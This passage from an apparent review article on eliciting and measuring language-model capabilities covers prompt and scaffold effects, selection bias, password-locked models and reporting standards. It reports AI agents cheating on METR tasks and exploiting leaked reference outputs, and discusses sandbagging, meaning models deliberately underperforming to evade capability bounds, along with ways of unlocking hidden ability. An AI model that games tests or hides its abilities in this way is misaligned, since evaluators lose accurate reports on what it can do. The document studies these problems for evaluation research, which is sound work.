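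These gains are measured against one general-purpose scaffold, in which the model acts only by writing Python, so they might shrink against a better baseline. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that each specialised scaffold may suit little beyond its own benchmark. They found that changing the scaffold substantially changed the ranking of models on most benchmarks. However, Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which scores shifted but the ranking stayed stable.

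The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR doesn't test Claude Code or Codex, but a reply posted below it points out that METR has tested both. The real disagreement is about how far the results of such tests generalize. Claude Code did exceptionally well with Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, but gave Opus 4.5 no clear advantage on METR's tasks.

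Both findings can be right. METR compared scaffolds that were all competent, gave the models millions of tokens and used mostly software tasks, which developers train their models hardest on. A scaffold may have little left to add under those conditions. The differences are still large when one scaffold lacks a useful tool, wastes its budget or suits the task badly. METR's measure is also so noisy that a non-significant result doesn't rule out a moderate gain.

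### Luck in choosing the best prompt

Trying many setups and reporting the best score overstates accuracy instead. Suppose 20 prompts would each get 50% right in the long run. On 250 questions, each measured score has a standard error of 3.2 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best score will be about 56%, with the extra 6 points due to chance.

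In general, the expected inflation is about

m(k) · SE · √(1 − ρ)

where m(k) is the average highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between two prompts' scores. If each prompt runs on its own questions, ρ is 0. If they all share the same questions, an easy batch raises every score together, which gives no prompt an advantage. The inflation in points, for 250 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, is:

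| Equally good prompts | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Shared questions (ρ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 4.0 |

Testers can remove this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on a separate, held-out set. The luck that helped the prompt win on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. Splitting the questions leaves fewer for the final score, so its confidence interval is wider. The chosen prompt also may not be the best one, in which case the score tends to understate the accuracy the model could reach.

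In the HELM study, the optimisers chose their prompts on separate questions, but Aali and colleagues then used the test questions themselves to pick the best of the five methods. That choice can have added only about 0.4 points to the average gain of 6, because the step-by-step prompt alone gained 5.7 points over HELM's prompt.

Scaffolds can also overfit, because their builders adjust them after watching a model fail. METR therefore measured the effect of its early scaffold work on new tasks that it had not used during development. But it had selected those tasks partly for being neither too easy nor too hard for its agents, which tends to make differences between the agents look larger.

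Picking the best of many attempts is legitimate when the attempts can be checked without an answer key. A program that runs twice as fast is a real improvement, even if 299 worse attempts came before it. But a long search will also produce attempts that exploit flaws in the test. In the graphics-processor study, METR threw out one suspiciously fast program that had apparently reused the correct output, which the reference solution had left in memory.

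In guidance for evaluators, METR (2024) recommends using the highest-performing version of a model and its scaffold. It allows testers to choose that version by its results on a relevant benchmark, which avoids using the final test to make the choice. For dangerous abilities, slightly overestimating a model may be safer than underestimating it.

### Other ways to overstate a model

A prompt can supply the method that the test is supposed to measure. "Write down who holds what after every swap" gives the model a procedure for solving the Claire puzzle. A high score with that prompt shows that the model can carry out the procedure, but not that it would have found it without help. Using the prompt is fair elicitation if the question is what a person with ordinary knowledge could get the model to do, but misleading if the question is whether the model can work out an approach by itself.

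Gains from further training are harder to interpret than gains from prompting. METR trained GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best programs its various agents had written. On 14 new tasks, this closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and the newer o3-mini. The training may have brought out an ability GPT-4o already had, or taught it techniques that other models had found. It takes separate tests to tell which.

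Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. The answers to the GAIA questions that Starace used are public, so the top scores of 84 to 85% on the easier ones may be partly due to memorized answers. Starace argues that memorization can't be the main reason for the scores, since accuracy still varied with the scaffold. This argument is weak because a better scaffold could also help a model recall an answer or find it online. Agents can also cheat. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

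Comparisons between models are misleading when one gets more prompting effort than the other. In the HELM results, Llama 3.3 70B beats Qwen3 4B by 57.2% to 47.8% when both use HELM's prompt, and by 64.2% to 60.4% when each uses its best prompt. If only Qwen uses its best prompt, the smaller model appears to win by 60.4% to 57.2%.

In its 2024 study, METR developed its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4 and then reused them for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it acknowledges may exaggerate the difference between the two models. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its later paper on time horizons, and less on the others.

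Testing every model with the same settings can still be unfair, because a scaffold may suit one model better than another. In preliminary results, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe, a scaffold that generates and rates several possible actions before each step. A fairer method is to give every model the same budget for trying setups, then score each model's best setup on questions that weren't used to choose it.

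## Telling a missing ability from one that was not elicited

Guessing gets a third of three-object tracking puzzles right. A model that gets 58% right with one prompt can track objects to some extent, even if it scores 33% with every other prompt. A model that has only ever scored 33% may lack the ability, or nobody may have found the setup that brings it out. In the notation of the elicitation gap, with c for the chance level, the two possible conclusions are:

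- The model has the ability: A(M, e) > c for at least one e in E.
- The model lacks the ability: A(M, e) ≤ c for every e in E.

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability. Showing that the ability is missing would require the model to fail in every possible setup, and these usually include far more prompts than anyone could try. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

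A score is a lower bound on ability only if the marking is sound and the model hasn't seen the questions before. Phi-4-Reasoning's score of 99.6% on a test where the right answer was always A is not evidence of ability. Luck can also raise a score, since a model that only guesses gets at least 96 of 250 three-option puzzles right (38.4%) about one time in 20.

A prompt meant to elicit an ability must not supply it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits an ability if it does the task well with a given prompt, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. If the task is to translate single French words, it is reasonable for the prompt to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to include a French–English dictionary. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this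 definition of possessing an ability makes it hard to show that a model lacks one, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

### An absence test for object tracking

*Don't Train It, Write It* needed a practical rule for absence because its aim was to add abilities to two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B. It calls an ability absent if the model never exceeds chance by more than 5 points in any of five conditions. Two use direct answers, on the 250 public puzzles and on 500 fresh ones. The other three use a chain of thought on the public puzzles: with the standard worked examples, with a looser rule for when the model stops writing, and with the algorithm explained in the prompt. These are the scores in percent, where web_of_lies is the BIG-Bench Hard task about who is lying:

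| Model | Task | Cut-off | Direct, public | Direct, fresh | Worked examples | Looser stopping | Algorithm given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Tracking, 3 objects | 38.3 | 31.6 | 28.8 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| | Tracking, 5 objects | 25.0 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| | Tracking, 7 objects | 19.3 | 13.6 | 14.0 | 17.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| | web_of_lies | 55.0 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
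| Gemma-3-1B | Tracking, 3 objects | 38.3 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 48.4 |
| | Tracking, 5 objects | 25.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 22.4 |
| | Tracking, 7 objects | 19.3 | 14.8 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| | web_of_lies | 55.0 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.8 |

With direct answers alone, all eight rows would look like missing abilities. When the models write out their reasoning, both can do web_of_lies and Gemma can track three objects, so three of the eight rows are not missing abilities. Gemma's 57.6% on three objects is about eight standard errors above chance, so luck can't explain it.

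The prompt that looked most helpful did not always produce the best score. Explaining the algorithm gave Qwen its highest score on web_of_lies, but Gemma scored 9 points lower on three-object tracking with the explanation than with the standard worked examples.

By the paper's rule, Qwen lacks object tracking at all three sizes. The evidence is weakest for three objects, where its best score was 38.0%, or 95 right answers out of 250. One more right answer would have put it over the cut-off. The 95% interval, 32.2% to 44.2%, includes both the accuracy expected from guessing and the accuracy of a model with modest ability. With any one prompt, a model whose true accuracy was 40% would miss the cut-off on 250 puzzles about 28% of the time, while a model at 45% would miss it less than 2% of the time. Qwen is therefore very unlikely to have a substantial ability under these prompts, but it could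 have a slight one. The evidence is stronger for five objects, where Qwen's best score was 17.6%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

Gemma's drop between three and five objects is harder to interpret. Suppose again that the model gets each swap right with a fixed probability and that any mistake makes the final answer a random guess. A score of 57.6% on three swaps then implies about 71% accuracy per swap, which would give 35% on five objects, but Gemma's best score there was 22.4%. Either each update gets harder when there are more people to track, or something else goes wrong in the longer replies, and calling tracking "present" at one size and "absent" at the next would obscure which explanation is right.

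The five conditions also leave out some obvious setups. They don't include writing a program, voting over several replies or further training.

### Writing an ability into the weights

In the main experiment, an AI coding agent added attention heads (the components that look up earlier tokens) and neurons to the existing layers of the two models, without training. On fresh tracking puzzles, the modified Qwen models averaged over 99% accuracy in a single pass at all three sizes.

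That score isn't a better estimate of what the original Qwen could do, because the new parts read the swaps and work out the final assignment themselves, following an algorithm from the agent's manual. An on-off gate keeps these parts at exactly zero on unrelated text, and the tracking modules left the original weights unchanged. This method supplies the missing computation, which a prompt can't do because it can only use what the network already computes.

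*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether AI agents can tell a blocked ability from a missing one by inspecting a model's weights, without running the model. The agents received the weights and a request to repair some skill. In some cases the model had the skill but something blocked it, such as a habit of getting stuck in a loop. In others the model had never learned the skill, and the agent was supposed to refuse. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task, about the same as guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.260, though the benchmark gives 0 to any run that its audit flags or that ends without a valid answer. There were only five such tasks, but the results give no evidence that current agents can replace behavioural tests by inspecting weights.

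### Password-locked models

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the true level of ability, so nobody can say how much of it an elicitation method missed. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities on purpose:

1. Take a strong model and a much weaker one.
2. Collect the weak model's answers to ordinary prompts, and the strong model's answers to prompts that contain a password.
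3. Train a copy of the strong model on both sets together.

The training data is

D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

where x is a question. Without the password, the locked model performs like the weak one. The tester tries to raise its score without using the password, then compares the result with the score the password gives, which is the known ceiling.

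A model can hide an ability better by imitating a weak model than by giving wrong answers. If it always chose a wrong option on the Claire puzzle and its variants, it would score 0% instead of a weak model's 33%, which would reveal that it could identify the right option.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on programming problems, competition mathematics, MMLU and explaining faults in code. They mainly tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example solutions. On the tasks with long answers, a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from.

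Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and on some tasks this worked even when each area had its own password. In two of the four tasks, training on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised accuracy, so these locks were evidently not very robust.

Results were much worse when the example solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models ended up more accurate than Llama but often far below the ceiling, however many examples they saw. Even with good examples, they stayed far below the ceiling at explaining faults in code. The researchers had originally trained that ability by rewarding good explanations, and imitating reference explanations couldn't match that training.

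Reinforcement learning, which needs no example solutions, also recovered most of the performance on programming and code faults, provided that the weak behaviour was good enough to start from. A model locked to imitate Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, did much worse on the competition problems because it hardly ever produced a right answer to reinforce.

A lock added by brief fine-tuning may not resemble an ability that stays hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models to apply a series of simple functions to four digits, a task similar to tracking swaps. Some models learned the functions first and got the lock afterwards, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the total was still small. Real hidden abilities could be even harder to elicit, because a locked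 model has had special training in the hidden skill, which may make that skill unusually easy to recover.

These locks are a poor test of prompting methods, because Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect them against clever prompts. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a tougher variant, made by taking a locked model and applying circuit breaking, which is further training that makes the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing. According to the paper, prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets it continue, recovers part of the hidden ability without training or solved examples. A partial recovery proves that some ability is hidden but doesn't show how much.

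### Measuring how much a model had to learn

If one example restores a model's programming skill, the example can't have taught it to program. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this intuition into a quantity. Before training on each example, they record how surprised the model is by the right answer. If the model gave that answer a probability p, the surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. For a three-option guess this is 1.58 bits, and for an answer that the model is 95% sure of it is 0.07 bits. The excess description length (EDL) is the total surprise over n training examples, minus what the finished model would show on n new ones:

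EDL = Σ log₂(1/pᵢ) − n · L

where pᵢ is the probability given to the i-th right answer just before training on it, and L is the finished model's average surprise on new questions.

Suppose three models all start at chance on tracking puzzles and each trains on 100 of them:

| Course of training | Final probability of the right answer | EDL |
|---|---|---|
| At chance for 2 examples, then 95% sure | 95% | 3 bits |
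| At chance for 60 examples, then 95% sure | 95% | 91 bits |
| At chance throughout | 33% | 0 bits |

The first two models start training with the same score and finish with the same score, but the first had to learn less to get there, which suggests that it already had most of what it needed. EDL can't be interpreted without the final score, because a model that learns nothing also has an EDL of zero, as the third row shows.

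One solved example can be enough if the model is only unsure what kind of answer is wanted. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all sensible replies to "What is 2 + 2?". Learning the answer format can also make a model appear to learn rapidly early in training, so they recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself.

A low EDL does not prove that the model already had the ability, because a model could learn a new but very simple rule, such as "the answer is always the last option", from a handful of examples. EDL also depends on the training method, and a badly chosen learning rate can produce a high EDL even when the model already has the ability.

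*Bits That Count* finds that, across several model families and tasks, eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

Another way to limit what training can teach is to restrict how many parameters it can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

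### Where elicitation ends and teaching begins

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training just 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much storage as the text "Let's think step by step." Everything the training changed had to fit into that space, which is too small to hold the information needed to teach a model arithmetic.

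Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change the style of its replies, perhaps toward longer solutions. A second table in their paper gives this some support. It lists the same model before training at 88.2% on the same benchmark, a baseline taken from another paper. Against that baseline, training 13 parameters added less than 4 points. The two baselines differ by 12 points even though the model is the same, so a change of setup may raise accuracy nearly as much as the training did.

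Although the training changed so few parameters, it used a lot of data. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, or about 90,000 attempts. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, and note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training. All of this evidence is from mathematics.

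Object tracking in the smallest models looks very different. As a comparison for its written weights, *Don't Train It, Write It* trained small add-on weights for the same two models on a budget of 25,600 examples. It then tested them on fresh puzzles with the familiar wording and on puzzles with new scenes, names and sentence structures, always with direct answers:

| Model | Objects | Familiar wording | New wording | Chance |
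|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 100.0% | 48.4% | 33.3% |
| | 5 | 86.4% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| | 7 | 80.9% | 28.5% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3 | 100.0% | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| | 5 | 24.8% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| | 7 | 15.6% | 12.9% | 14.3% |

Training clearly improved Qwen's tracking, but it took thousands of examples, and most of the gain disappeared when the problems used different people and objects. This suggests that the training taught the ability. When a locked model recovers after one example and then does well on other kinds of problem, the example seems to have elicited an ability the model already had. Neither sign is decisive by itself, because intensive training on one template might also tie an existing general skill to that template.

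A useful control would be to give the same training to a similar model known to lack the relevant knowledge. If that model improves just as fast, the training is teaching the ability rather than eliciting it. Many models have no such counterpart, and there is probably no sharp boundary between the clear cases of missing and unelicited abilities. For example, a model can correctly update a list after one swap and still need practice to do it seven times in a row.

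### When a test can support an upper bound

For a dangerous ability, a tester usually wants an upper bound, or some assurance that the model will not do better than a certain level. No test provides that for every possible setup. Whether a test can provide it for a restricted set of setups depends on which of two things the tester wants to limit.

An evaluation may try to set an upper bound on what people could get out of a model if they tried. The testers stand in for those people and prompt, scaffold or fine-tune the model as well as they can. The bound is reasonable if the testers have more skill, time, money and access than anyone likely to misuse the model. It can become outdated as elicitation methods improve. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests, but once the weights are public, the bound has to hold against every method that anyone invents later.

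Another question is how the model might behave in use, where some input may bring out an ability that no test prompt did. If the test prompts are a random sample of real ones, then after 300 failures and no successes, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such prompts would succeed. A million requests could still include nearly 10,000 successes. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers, who don't choose their prompts at random.

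Fine-tuning on the task itself gives stronger evidence if three conditions hold. Whatever holds the model back on the test questions must also hold it back on the training questions, or training can't correct it. The training must reward the best performance the model is capable of, and it must include enough examples to take effect. In the password experiments, training models to imitate a weaker model's solutions failed the second condition and left much of the hidden ability unrecovered. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which used examples written by an earlier Claude model. Human examples could have the same drawback if a model's best strategy differs from the ones humans use. A model may also underperform on purpose, which weakens any upper bound on ability inferred from fine-tuning. *Auditing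 Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

The two kinds of bound differ for Qwen2.5-1.5B. People who only prompt it with five-object tracking puzzles will very probably get answers no better than guesses. But anyone can download the model and train it to 86% accuracy on puzzles with a fixed wording. Whether that training elicited the ability or taught it hardly matters to someone worried about what others could do with the model.

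## Reporting capability so that others can read it

Published papers seldom give enough detail for readers to tell whether a low score is due to the model or the setup. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested named language models on applied tasks in medicine, law, programming, education and other fields. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extracted the details from each paper, and two people coded a sample by hand to check the extraction.

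### What published papers leave out

The audit compares the best model in each paper with the frontier, meaning the strongest model publicly available when the tests ran. It measures the gap on an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind the frontier. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5.

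The size of that gap is shaky, because only 18.4% of the full texts state when the tests took place. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. An earlier date means that fewer newer models were available to test, so the assumption matters a lot:

| Assumed date of the tests | Median distance from the frontier |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 points |
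| 180 days before | 10.45 points |
| 365 days before | 3.83 points |
| Only papers that state a date | 3.52 points |

Many papers also write just "ChatGPT", without a version, and the audit counts these as GPT-3.5 Turbo. If every such mention instead means the strongest OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT, the median distance falls to 2.21 points. That assumption is extreme, but the GPT-3.5 Turbo default tends to overstate the distance. In 189 of these papers the full text named a specific model, and the default overstated the distance in 119 of them and never understated it. Typical papers probably do test outdated models, but the available data leave a wide range for how outdated they are. Half a sentence in each paper naming the model version would have removed most of this uncertainty.

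About 52.5% of the abstracts contain conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. In a hypothetical example from the audit, an abstract claims that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, when the study tested GPT-4o mini with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The 95% interval for the estimate is 47.3% to 57.9%, and the estimate changes to 50.2% or 58.6% depending on which of the two human coders' labels are used as the standard. Some of these general claims may be justified, because a study of many strong models under good conditions can support a broader conclusion than a study of one weak model. The estimate includes both without distinguishing them.

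The settings that matter most for elicitation are the ones papers most often omit. These are the shares of full texts that report each detail, among the papers to which it applies:

| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Only 111 of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode said whether it was on. In tests by Ding and colleagues, switching that mode on or off changed Qwen3.5-27B's score by 35 points. Gringras and Salahshoor could retrieve the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, with medicine and education overrepresented, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Their figure for prompting may also include papers that described their strategy without printing the prompt. They cite an audit by Ko and colleagues, which found that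 96.9% of 159 medical studies in leading journals gave the model version but only 49.1% gave the exact prompts.

None of this proves that the papers' conclusions are wrong. If outdated models were the main source of pessimistic findings, we would expect papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The audit found no such difference (−0.29 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20).

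### How missing settings could add up

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how several weak settings might combine. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, and multiply it by nine fractions, each standing for the share of performance that survives one downgrade:

80.8% × g₁ × g₂ × … × g₉ ≈ 9.9%

The nine fractions multiply to about 0.12, so the model would keep about 12% of its original performance. Even nine settings that each keep 90% would together leave 39%.

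The trouble is where the fractions come from. Four of them are:

| Setting | Fraction kept | Models behind the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4 |
| Model tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o |

Every row compares different models, sometimes without changing the setting. The "tools" fraction compares two companies' models in the same scaffold, with no tools removed. The scaffold fraction includes any improvements Anthropic made between 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. When METR tested GPT-4 in different scaffolds in 2024, on other tasks, the simplest scaffold achieved 79% of the best one's success rate. The five fractions not in the table are estimates interpolated from other published comparisons, and they average about 0.84.

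Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the settings act independently. If they don't, the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose a model can solve a tracking puzzle either by writing out its steps or by running a program. Removing one option doesn't lower its score, so multiplication predicts no loss from removing both, but with neither the model can only guess. If the model instead needs both options to score 90% and scores 30% with only one, multiplication predicts 10% with neither, when the real score might still be 30%.

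Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge these problems and present the figure as an illustration. To measure the effect, someone would have to change only the settings of a single model. Nine on-off settings have 512 combinations, but testing a well-chosen subset would be enough to find the largest interactions. Until someone does this, multiplying a published score by eight to correct for poor elicitation is unjustified.

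### Checklists for testers

VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose, covers what a paper should disclose. METR's 2024 guidelines are mostly about what testers should do before they have anything to report. Between them sits the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union for outside evaluators who run automated tests. Here is how the three handle elicitation:

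| | VERSIO-AI | METR | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | exact identifier, provider, test dates, reason for choosing this tier | use the best-performing version | version, provider and known serving details |
| Reasoning | on or off, and the effort level | allow chain of thought at the very least | effort level, set to suit the purpose |
| Prompt | prompting strategy | improve it on development tasks | every change, the reason and the effect |
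| Tools and scaffold | report both | supply the best available | mostly left to guidance on agents |
| Separate tuning questions | no item | yes | yes, in addition to a small exploratory set |
| Failures | no item | explain every test run that fell short | read transcripts, especially of failed runs |
| Repeated attempts | sampling settings and runs per question | several runs per task | several trials per question, with uncertainty |

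A paper could satisfy all of VERSIO-AI with one careless prompt and reasoning switched off, as long as it disclosed this and kept its conclusions equally narrow. The disclosure would still be useful, because readers would know how little had been done to bring out the model's ability. The minimum version, Core 3, takes about two sentences to state the exact model, whether reasoning was on, and whether the paper's claim is about the frontier, models in ordinary deployment or one tier of models.

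Core 3 omits the test date, which is odd because missing dates made the audit's own headline figure much less precise. A separate specification of the same checklist treats the model version and the date as the essential items. Gringras and Salahshoor say they haven't yet reconciled the two specifications.

METR's guidelines ask much more of the tester. They sort failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as a software bug, a refusal or a time limit set too low.
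- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model might reason wrongly about a technical concept, for example.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere.

Testers work on all three using a set of development tasks. On the final test, they may still fix spurious failures but not real ones. In object tracking, for example, a reply cut off before its final line would be a spurious failure, and a wrongly recorded swap would be a real one.

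METR lets testers deal with a spurious failure by fixing it and rerunning the task, patching it and continuing, or counting the attempt as a success. Rerunning is by far the safest. Replies without a readable answer would sometimes have been wrong, and in Manik and Wang's TruthfulQA results about 15% of the readable answers were wrong. Counting spurious failures as successes makes more sense when the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous ability. For the same reason, METR treats a drop in the final score from excluding or repeating runs as a warning sign.

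Failures on easy tasks are also a warning sign, because they suggest poor elicitation. Occasional successes on very hard tasks may mean that a lucky guess is enough. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the setup has overfitted. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. This is one of the few items in any of these schemes that another team can test experimentally, by looking for such an improvement. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and, when it wrote them, had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

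The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used its own checklist since July 2025. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot, fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They also record what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It also admits that part of the work is craft, and treats its advice on that part as provisional.

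The International Network's most specific advice is to put two to five questions in an exploratory set, 70 to 80% in a tuning set and the other 20 to 30% in the final test. For the 250 tracking puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard, that leaves 50 to 75 for the final test, so a score near 50% would have a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the sets' absolute size matters more. If the puzzles come from a generator, it is better to generate several hundred new ones for the final test.

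### Official rules

Most official guidance on elicitation is voluntary, and some is unfinished. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, the US federal agency for measurement standards, invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft known as AI 800-2. The International Network builds on that draft, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". A newer NIST draft, open for comment until February 22, 2027, is about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what people can do.

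The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has stricter language. Its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. Internal validity means the result holds for the test as it was run and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. External validity means the result carries over to conditions outside the test. Poor elicitation can undermine both. If an output limit cuts off the model's reasoning, the score partly measures the limit. If people will use the model with tools but the test withholds them, the score is weak evidence of how the model will perform in that use.

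*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Separate intervals can hide a real difference between two models that answered the same questions, so evaluators should publish the score for every question as well as the total.

NIST's AI 800-3 describes a more elaborate method that estimates the difficulty of individual questions and the accuracy of the models together. NIST tested it on 22 models and three benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, and in many cases it gave more precise estimates than current techniques.

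### One prompt for everyone or the best for each

The strongest argument for a common prompt is that anyone can repeat the test, and nobody can favour a model by working harder on its prompt. It also requires far fewer replies. Testing six models on 250 puzzles takes 1,500 replies, and trying 20 prompts on each model first would take another 30,000.

Using the same prompt can still test models under different conditions. "Reply with one letter" stops an ordinary model from writing out its reasoning, while a reasoning model may produce thousands of hidden tokens before answering. A shared prompt can also happen to suit one model better than others. In the HELM comparison, the ranking changed on five of seven benchmarks when each model got its best prompt.

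Best-effort testing gets closer to what a model can do, but it also makes the result depend on the tester. A skilled team may get a higher score from a mediocre model than a careless team gets from a good one. Giving every model the same budget for trying setups helps, but equal spending, equal tokens and equal working hours are different standards, and a team will need fewer hours with a model it already knows well. Reports should therefore state how much effort went into a best-effort score.

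According to the International Network, marking should always be the same for every model, because otherwise the scores measure different standards, but how far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

Comparing models with both a common prompt and each model's best setup is useful. If model X leads under both conditions, the ranking is fairly reliable. If X leads under one and model Y under the other, the report should give both results, because a single ranking would hide the difference. A buyer who plans to use the models without any tuning may care more about the common-prompt score.

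To predict accuracy in ordinary use, evaluators need a sample of prompts that people really write, run with the product's default settings. A best-effort score will usually overestimate the accuracy customers get, because they don't optimise over 20 templates on a validation set. A benchmark prompt with an artificial answer format may underestimate it. Evaluators should also state which users they mean and how those users ask questions. ISED distinguishes typical users from specialists, and asking a question once from asking it in hundreds of different ways.

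Testers need to try their best to elicit a dangerous ability before ruling it out, because a score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. How much effort is enough depends on which attackers they are worried about. AISI considers how well different attackers could apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject and how much computing power they have. Testers need different token budgets and scaffolds to represent a lone amateur and a well-funded group, and they could report a result for each. METR (2024) sets a token budget for every task in its general procedure. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, testers should report that, because somebody with more money could get a higher score.

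Evaluators should try a simple prompt first, because a more extensive search is needed only if that prompt fails to bring out the ability.

Reporting both scores makes sense whichever of these purposes the result serves, because the tester rarely knows who will read it or how they will use it, and because the difference between the scores is itself informative. A model that scores 15% with a common prompt and 89% with a better setup is very different from one that scores 15% with both, but a leaderboard that used only the common prompt would score them the same.

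The exception to full disclosure is material that is risky to publish. A prompt that brings out a dangerous ability can also be used to misuse the model, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. ISED recommends giving such material only to those who need it, such as developers and government institutes, and describing it in general terms for everyone else. The model version, effort level, token budget and number of setups tried are seldom sensitive, so evaluators can nearly always publish them.

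### A specimen report

The following report is invented, including the model, the dates and all the results. It shows how little space the necessary details take for a simple task.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-8B, version 2026-10-01, run at 16-bit precision on the testers' own computers |
| Test dates | November 2 to 6, 2026 |
| Purpose | To find out whether the model can track seven objects, and under what conditions |
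| Task | Tracking puzzles with seven people, seven swaps and seven options; chance level 14.3% |
| Questions | 200 puzzles for choosing a setup and 500 others for the final test, all newly generated in the style of BIG-Bench Hard |
| Reasoning mode and tools | The model has no separate reasoning mode; no tools |
| Search for a setup | 12 setups tried in six working hours; the best got 183 of the 200 tuning puzzles right (91.5%) |
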